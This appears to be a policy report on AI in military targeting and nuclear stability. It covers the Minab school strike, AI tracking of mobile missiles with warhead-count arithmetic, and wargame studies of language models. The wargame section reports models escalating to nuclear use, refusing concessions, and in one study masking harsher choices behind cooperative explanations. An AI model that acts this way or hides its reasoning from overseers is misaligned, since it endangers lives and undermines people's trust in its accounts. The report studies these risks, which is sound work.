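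The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once been part of a naval base. The New York Times (2026), which spoke to people briefed on the Pentagon's early findings, reported that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as military. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly set the coordinates from this entry without checking it against current images.

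The missiles struck on a school morning. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), which summarises a UN report, describes two hits a short time apart, the second on the upper floor, where children had gone after the first. O'Connor puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children. Other counts range up to 175 or more, the figure a UN expert gave in a UN debate in March.

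People had several chances to catch the error. An analyst reportedly questioned the military label as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that no one saw the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. The Pentagon's target-development platform also had built-in alerts that prompted officials to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

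O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes given in press reports. The evidence for over-reliance on AI is much less specific than the evidence for the other two. Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists. If the school was on one of them, the rush of the first day is a poor excuse, because planners had years to correct the entry. Maven's record at recognising objects also explains little. Air Force Times puts its accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, but those figures date from 2024 and the problem at Minab was a label in a database. An algorithm that compared the label with a recent photograph might have saved the school.

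Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right in the same sense that Fogarty was right about Aegis. If Maven issued the warnings, the software did part of its job and people overrode it. But software can work as designed and still make a warning too easy to dismiss, or present a ten-year-old label as if it were as reliable as a photograph taken yesterday. Automation bias would make either flaw worse. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without the system's logs, so the absence of evidence does little for now to show that the software was not at fault.

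Some of the failure had nothing to do with software. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled a programme to reduce civilian deaths in which Bryant had worked. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

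The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. In 1988, it published a censored version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks of the shootdown.

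### How a wrong target misleads an opponent

Accurate weapons make this kind of mistake look deliberate. When bombs were inaccurate, a government whose school or embassy was hit could believe that the enemy had been aiming at something else. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN investigators found the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding fits either an outdated database entry or a decision to kill children, and no one can tell which from the crater.

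China faced the same problem in May 1999, when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia and killed three people. The United States said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency and that their databases listed the embassy at its old address. China rejected the explanation, largely because it did not believe such a capable military could be so careless, and better AI would make carelessness even harder to believe.

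Bayes' rule shows why this could matter in a nuclear crisis. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent has begun a campaign to destroy its nuclear forces. A missile then hits one of its nuclear command posts. Suppose such a hit is 90% likely in a disarming campaign, and 1% likely, through error, in a limited war. The chance of a disarming campaign rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = about 91%.

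If the government knows that targeting errors are common and puts the chance of an accidental hit at 10%, the answer is only 50%. With the threshold of 0.6 from the earlier example, the first government would strike and the second would wait. So each side has some interest in its rival knowing how often its own forces hit the wrong target. But a state planning a real disarming strike would also benefit from a reputation for accidents.

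A misread accident does not always make a war worse. Many historians think that the loss of Flight 655 helped persuade Iran's leaders to accept a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, because they took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, their misjudgment of American intent happened to favour peace. Minab probably had little effect on Iran's view of American aims, because strikes on the same day killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's ambassador to the UN has nonetheless cited American use of AI as a danger. O'Connor quotes him telling the Security Council in November that rapid technological change increases "the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties".

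Early official statements have done little to establish what happened. On the day of the 1988 shootdown, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been descending at about 450 knots outside the civil air corridor, but the tapes later contradicted this. In 2026 President Trump said that Iran itself had bombed the school, and The Intercept reported that the US military would not endorse the claim. A munitions analyst told Michigan Public (2026) that the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, the type of missile involved. False early statements also give an opponent less reason to believe later corrections.

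### Who can investigate

Four kinds of investigator are available, and only the accused military can order anyone to hand over a log.

| Investigator | Mandate | Access to evidence | System logs and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Civil aviation, including attacks on airliners | What the states involved provide | Only if the state agrees |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Serious violations of the law of war, between states that accept its role | Parties' evidence, witnesses and site visits, with their cooperation | Only if the state agrees |
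| UN Human Rights Council missions | Whatever the Council's resolution covers; the accused state need not consent | Witnesses, satellite images, published material, documents that states supply | No power to demand them |
| National military | Its own forces | Its own records and personnel; usually not the site or the victims | Full access |

ICAO came closest to the machine's data in 1988, but mostly second-hand. It relied largely on Fogarty's report for events aboard the Vincennes, and nobody ever recovered the airliner's flight recorders. It therefore depended on the US Navy to be candid, and the Navy was not fully so. Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. Still, ICAO gave Iran an official account from a non-American body. Iran took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments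 settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to victims' families without accepting legal liability. ICAO has no authority over an attack on a school, and no comparable agency exists for attacks on buildings.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing panel of 15 experts with a secretariat in Switzerland, seems well suited to investigate Minab, but it would need the consent of the states involved. Its powers come from Article 90 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. More than 70 states have accepted the Commission's competence in advance, so any of them can request an inquiry into another. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, so each would have to consent case by case. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the American and Afghan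 governments did not accept the Commission's offer to investigate. The Commission has carried out one inquiry in over 30 years, into an explosion that killed a paramedic with an international monitoring team in eastern Ukraine in 2017.

The investigators who did examine Minab came from the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran. The Council created the mission in 2022 because of Iran's treatment of protesters, and the UN Human Rights Council programme for September 2026 describes the mission's report as one on the protests that began in December 2025. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, lists its evidence as 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Iran did not let the team into the country. The investigators also wrote to the US government three times and got no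 reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. The White House called the Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which is hard to square with the charge of bias. From its evidence, the mission could establish what hit the school and that the missile was aimed there, but not what the officers who chose the target had on their screens.

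The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An honest mistake after proper checks need not be a crime, but recklessly ignoring a warning might be. A log showing which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and how quickly would help investigators tell the two apart.

### What would have to change

States would first have to keep the right records, which for a system like Maven would include the source and date of each piece of intelligence, the software version, its recommendation, any warnings, and the name of the officer who approved the strike. The Vincennes inquiry could correct the crew's memories because Aegis taped its data automatically. Keeping records for a targeting platform that draws on several databases and a language model takes more deliberate effort, because a later update can overwrite the state of any of them.

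The Fact-Finding Commission would need the consent of the states involved and staff who can read software logs. It could examine how a target was chosen even if its treaty does not mention AI. ICAO's members could agree that a state whose forces shoot down an airliner must give investigators the relevant radar and identification data. The Human Rights Council could include targeting software in a mission's mandate, but it cannot force a government to cooperate. The Security Council can impose binding duties, as it did in 2005 when it required Syria to cooperate with an inquiry into the murder of Lebanon's former prime minister Rafik Hariri. However, the United States could veto any such resolution on Minab.

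Militaries object that sharing logs would expose their secrets, and for some of the data they are right. Raw sensor readings would reveal how sharp American satellite images are, and a list of what the algorithms missed would show an enemy how to hide from them. In Minab's case, investigators would be asking for this material while Iran and the United States were still fighting.

The objection is much weaker for the facts that matter most here. Iran would learn little about how to defeat Maven from the date of the photograph behind a target entry or the number of warnings an officer dismissed, and anonymous officials have already given much of this information to reporters. In 1988 the Navy published altitudes, speeds and transponder readings from Aegis, then its most advanced air defence system. Secrecy also protects governments from embarrassment, as the long silence about the Vincennes's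 position showed.

A government could let a few cleared experts from neutral countries read the logs on its own premises and publish only their answers to agreed questions. Article 90 already provides some of this confidentiality, because the Commission may not publish its findings unless all the parties ask it to. Victims' families have good reason to dislike that rule, but a confidential report may be enough for two governments trying to find out whether a strike was an accident.

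The military could also guard against tampering by depositing a cryptographic hash of its logs with an international body soon after every strike. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different hash. The deposit would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but if the state later opened the logs, investigators could check that nobody had altered them since the deposit. The hash could not show whether the logs were complete or truthful when it was deposited.

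## Using AI to find mobile missiles and submarines

Nuclear-armed states protect their missiles by burying them in hardened silos, hiding them on trucks and in submarines, and building more than an enemy could destroy. They do this to have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A government with this capability can wait out an alarm that may be false, and its rival has little to gain from striking first. AI that finds hidden weapons could make it look feasible to launch a counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear ones, rather than its cities.

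Hiding missiles matters more than it once did because silos protect them less. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press for Harvard's Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, better navigation and guidance had raised the chance to about 90%.

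### What AI adds to the search

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Satellites have since become far cheaper and more numerous. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes the fleet of one American company, Planet. The company's 21 SkySat satellites photograph a given place six times a day on average, and Planet plans to raise that to as many as 30. More than 150 smaller Planet satellites photograph the whole Earth every day in less detail.

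Satellites take more pictures than analysts can look at, but image-recognition software can search them all. There are plenty of pictures to train it on, since China parades its missile trucks through Beijing. Radar satellites still work at night and under cloud, when cameras fail. Radar can pick out a moving vehicle because motion towards or away from the satellite changes the frequency of the echo. Intercepted radio signals may reveal that a missile unit is active somewhere in a district. Software that combines all three sources could use the radio signals to decide which radar images to search first.

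### A launcher on the road

Suppose a satellite spots a missile launcher and then loses it. If the launcher can drive at 50 km/h, after t hours it is somewhere within a circle of radius 50t kilometres, which has an area of π × (50t)² square kilometres. That area is about 7,850 square kilometres after one hour, but only about 218 after ten minutes. Cutting the delay to a sixth cuts the area to a thirty-sixth, which is why fast image processing is valuable to an attacker.

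The launcher also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, put the flight time of an American submarine-launched missile at 14 minutes over 4,000 kilometres. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away, so each warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road. China then had 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. The number of warheads needed to cover every road the launcher could have reached is the area within its reach, in square kilometres, multiplied by 0.17 and divided by 5.75.

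| Delay between the last sighting and firing | Area when the warheads arrive | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 430 sq km | about 13 |
| 10 minutes | about 1,260 sq km | about 37 |
| 1 hour | about 11,950 sq km | about 350 |

AI can shorten the detection delay but not the missile's flight time, so an attacker would need about 13 warheads per launcher even if detection were instant. Li thought launchers on poor roads would travel at only 20 to 40 km/h, which cuts the number to between two and eight. China was expected to have about 20 of these missiles, and the United States had more than enough warheads to target them all at that rate. Li concluded that moving around would not protect the launchers if American satellites could find them. China has since enlarged its arsenal, and attacking 100 launchers with 13 warheads each would take 1,300 warheads.

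Finding the launchers is harder because they can move under cloud, which cameras can't see through, and beside buildings, which block radar. Li calculated that a radar satellite would have less than a one in four chance of seeing a launcher driving next to a row of three-storey buildings. Radar that looks for motion also misses vehicles that have stopped or are moving across its line of sight. Driving faster widens the area where a launcher could be, but makes it easier for radar to detect.

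False detections increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If a country has 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries of similar size, software that recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers will report 95 real targets and 100 false ones. If the country adds 200 decoys and the software mistakes half of them for launchers, the list grows to 295. Attacking every target on it with 13 warheads each would take about 3,800, more than the 3,066 that Li counted on American submarines and land-based missiles in 2007. The list would still omit five launchers. Analysts could remove some of the lorries and decoys, but if checking took ten minutes, each remaining target would need 37 warheads instead of 13.

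### Submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar picks up the sounds of a submarine's machinery and propeller along with the noise of waves and shipping, and AI can help separate the two. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined this use of AI along with quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Of these, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

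Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better software is of limited help in finding submarines. An algorithm tuned to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms, and the ocean distorts sound in ways that keep changing. Submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Searchers must also cover a large area, because a submarine travelling quietly at 10 km/h could be anywhere within about 181,000 square kilometres a day after they lose track of it.

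Others expect more from new sensors. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, points to radar satellites that look for faint ripples on the surface and to instruments that measure a submarine's effect on the Earth's magnetic field. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer Chinese network that runs from the seabed to space. Sanchez's study is the better guide to what such sensors can detect because it compares the technologies directly. The Chinese network may still matter close to China. Stefanick argues that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, so they will probably protect a country's own submarines before they expose a distant enemy's.

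Because of geography, any improvement in American sonar would worry China and Russia more than a similar Chinese or Russian improvement would worry the United States. American submarines sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, whereas Chinese and Russian submarines leave from ports near American allies and often stay in bastions, home waters that their navies defend with ships, aircraft and mines.

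### How complete a first strike would have to be

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is steadily undermining states' ability to hide and protect nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons. They also advise against cutting its arsenal, because cuts would leave an attacker with fewer targets while the threat to those targets from conventional weapons, sensors and cyber tools keeps growing. They think hiding is still possible, and they expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive an attack.

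In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas reply that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines. The later studies by Stefanick and Sanchez support that objection. The objection does not settle much about whether Chinese or North Korean missile trucks would survive.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a broader case against the erosion thesis in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, they explained that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, because one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender only needs to make the attacker doubt that this would work, and can do so cheaply with netting over roads, decoy trucks, jamming, or recordings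 of a submarine played through an underwater speaker.

An attacker's chance of destroying every launcher falls sharply as the arsenal grows. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten launchers in a force is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Against 100 launchers it is about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. In practice, the outcomes would not be independent, because a new kind of camouflage that fools the software would save many launchers at once.

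In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) writes that many scholars assume missile crews will operate their launchers badly. MacDonald finds that the launchers can easily survive despite today's sensors if crews make simple changes to how they move and hide them.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Karadeniz (2025), who reviewed the book, describes his "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an opponent. Geist thinks that the limits of reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness impossible, even with more data. His argument is persuasive when applied to finding every last missile. But deception is also risky, because a rival that detects many fake launchers leaving their bases may think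 that the state is preparing to attack.

Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could fully test such a system without starting a war. That ought to make leaders cautious, but the players in Schneider's wargames trusted an untested cyber weapon.

Countermeasures might not keep up if AI advances quickly. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could upset mutual deterrence, and Lalwani grants that a very rapid advance might change the calculation. The United States gained a large advantage during the Cold War, when it became good at following Soviet submarines through narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Lieber and Press write that in some periods it trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy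 answers that this never came close to allowing a successful first strike on the whole Soviet arsenal, because it also included land-based missiles.

For the United States, Russia and probably China, the evidence supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least while defenders have years to adapt. The evidence is weaker for North Korea and Pakistan, whose forces are so small that an attacker is less likely to miss some of their weapons. An attacker's missile defences would add to the problem, because they work best against weak, uncoordinated retaliation.

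### What a state does when it fears exposure

A government cannot see how well its rival's tracking software works, so it has to plan around what it fears the software can do. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, writes about the prospect of transparent oceans, where submarines could no longer hide, that "serious possibilities are enough to keep decision-makers up at night". SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. Conventional attacks can raise the same fear, and the reported Indian strikes near Pakistani nuclear sites in 2025 may have done so.

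In a crisis, such a government might first disperse its launchers. Dispersed launchers are harder to destroy, but moving them exposes them to radar and alarms the rival, as dispersing bombers does.

A state might also delegate authority to launch, in case an attack kills its leaders or cuts their communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. These arrangements make a first strike less tempting, since killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. But if more officers can launch during a crisis, there are more chances for one of them to misjudge an alarm.

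The most dangerous response to tracking is to prepare to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. This makes tracking less useful to the attacker, because the launchers may be empty when the warheads reach them. But it also makes false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983 far more dangerous, because a leader who expects to lose the missiles cannot wait for proof that the attack is real.

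Similarly, Horowitz (2026) finds that states that are more confident in their second-strike forces seem less likely to integrate AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. American progress in tracking could therefore lead a rival worried about its forces to automate its response, even if the tracking would have failed in a war.

### Why treaties protected spy satellites

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites. It also forbade deliberate concealment that would stop those satellites from checking compliance. Later arms treaties repeated both rules. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

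The United States and the Soviet Union protected each other's reconnaissance satellites in 1972 because they had few other ways to verify a treaty, as Moscow would not accept inspectors on its territory. Each side also gained from letting the other count its missiles, since a rival that could count them had less reason to assume the worst. And the pictures were of limited use for attacking mobile missiles. Many American satellites still dropped their film to Earth in capsules, so a photograph could be days or weeks old before an analyst saw it. That was soon enough to count silos, but a mobile launcher would have moved by then.

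AI removes much of the delay in analysing satellite images, so a satellite that verifies a treaty can now help to target the missiles it counts. The START treaty of 1991 partly addressed this problem. In peacetime, it confined road-mobile launchers to small areas around their bases, where satellites could count them, and let each side ask the other to display them in the open. In a crisis, a state could disperse its launchers to protect them. A future treaty could use the same arrangement, but its weakness is that launchers would leave the agreed areas just when the rival state was most nervous.

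### Which new limits states could check

A ban on interfering with warning satellites would be the easiest new rule to monitor, because a satellite's operator usually knows when it stops working. Proving who caused the fault is harder, especially after a cyberattack. In a partial precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

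A state might want to attack tracking satellites to hide its missiles. Lalwani notes that destroying these satellites in a crisis would open gaps through which launchers could move. A treaty could protect early-warning satellites but not tracking satellites, though this was easier to imagine when the two kinds flew in different orbits. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites in low orbit to take over early warning. That would make early warning harder to disable, but it would also put warning and tracking satellites in similar orbits, and perhaps have the same satellites do both jobs.

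Limits on tracking itself would be much harder to check. Stefanick cites a proposal for the United States to restrict anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines. China could count American attack submarines in port, but it might not detect one following its own submarines. American attack submarines also hunt ordinary warships, so Washington would be giving up a capability that is useful in a conventional war. Limits on software would be even harder to check, because a program that finds conventional missile trucks needs little change to find nuclear ones. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes this spillover from the search for mobile missiles into the nuclear arena.

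States could instead agree to leave certain areas unwatched. This might work in part at sea, where a country can place its own sensors around a bastion and detect some intruders. It would fail on land because satellites cross every country, outsiders can't tell whether one has switched off its camera, and the company Planet already photographs the whole Earth every day. A country could also use an unwatched area to hide missiles that a treaty forbade.

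Talks about doctrine can begin without verification, although neither side could be certain that the other was telling the truth. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and for concrete steps away from prompt retaliation. In 2007, Li recommended a US-China dialogue on tracking, arguing that neither country could be confident of an advantage. Officers could discuss which submarine operations the other side would interpret as an attack on its deterrent, and what they would do if a warning satellite stopped transmitting. Later exercises would give each side some evidence of whether the other had meant what it said.

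The 1972 agreements also created a forum for complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials could privately question an unexplained cover over a silo or suspected interference. New START had a similar commission, but its mandate ended with the treaty. The United States and China have never had one. The United States and Russia could revive theirs to deal only with satellite interference, without first agreeing on how many missiles each may keep. China would have more reason to hesitate, because answering questions about its launchers could help the United States find them.

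## Experiments with AI models and human decision-makers in simulated crises

A president deciding whether to believe an AI system's list of enemy launchers would have no record of how such systems behaved in earlier nuclear crises, so researchers simulate crises instead. In some simulations, language models play or advise national leaders. In others, people play the leaders and researchers vary the technology available to them.

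### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The powers were loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and one had the stronger nuclear arsenal while the other had the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fears of a nuclear first strike.

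Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one by the strategist Herman Kahn, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack. The models read a description of each action but not its score on Payne's scale. The side with the higher score gained territory that turn, and a big enough lead won the game. Each action at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs up the ladder. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

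At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond a first nuclear warning. The table covers the 14 sides that each model played, including both sides of its game against itself, but counts wins against other models only.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
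|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Twelve games had a deadline, set between turns 12 and 20, at which the side with more territory won. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used nuclear weapons on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight it played with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, ordered several tactical nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes into all-out war. Just before the strikes, Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats and had forecast a conventional attack.

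No model chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### The 2024 studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations where a single model controlled all eight fictional nations. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each simulation ran for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. Every turn, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation, often through arms races, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. There were sudden, hard-to-predict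 jumps in escalation, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president on a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using an AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia, and planned what to do next. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams playing the same game.

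Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The players hardly disagreed in their simulated discussions, which is a serious defect in a stand-in for a national security council.

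### Newer models and contrary findings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in Payne's tournament, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. None of the experiments described here includes those three, but several from 2026 include models released after the ones Payne used and before the latest three.

The largest experiment is a joint study by CSIS, an American research institute, and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers.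 The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

This result differs from Payne's partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would occur in about 48% of games (1 − 0.98³²). But nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games, so other factors must also have contributed.

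Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got far more recommendations for nuclear strikes by changing the question. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The prompt stated that the country's leadership expected to win, that launching would win at once, and that the enemy could not retaliate. It did not mention victims. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English-language run, even when its side was about to win anyway. The same model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study.

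Language also affected launch rates. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in any language.

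Two other studies looked at crises below the nuclear level. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them to think in terms of coercion. Escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear war. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. All six chose harsher actions in the second round but explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so an official who read only the explanations would probably have missed the change.

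The clearest contrary finding comes from *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two sides found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so the experiment cannot show whether the goal or the free choice of moves made the difference. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also reports simulations in which nuclear use, when it occurred, usually stayed limited.

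### Why the models escalate

League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause the escalation. The nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the texts that the models are trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

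Payne's rules lend some support to League and Dawson. The player who chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory, so conceding meant losing it. Until a player used a nuclear weapon, threatening cities earned no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat, which made the first strike more valuable. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The wording of the first-strike scenario also encouraged escalation. Both players read that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

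Payne responds to a related objection, that the Cold War setting had primed the models, by noting that they behaved very differently under identical instructions. This is a good answer to the claim that the prompt determined everything, because shared rules cannot explain why Claude threatened cities more often than Gemini did. But the rules could still have made all three models escalate more, and the tournament had no version with neutral scoring to test this.

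The strikes counted in the 20 games may also include accidents, because the accident rule can raise a nuclear threat by one rung, which makes it a limited nuclear strike.

Twenty-one games are also too few to settle much about rare events. Payne describes Claude's avoidance of all-out war as a "bright red line", but a model that started such a war in 15% of games would still have about a 10% chance (0.85¹⁴) of starting none in 14. The deadline effect is larger, but each scenario either always had a deadline or never did, so Payne could not fully separate time pressure from the scenario's other features. Also, three of GPT-5.2's four defeats without a deadline were against Claude.

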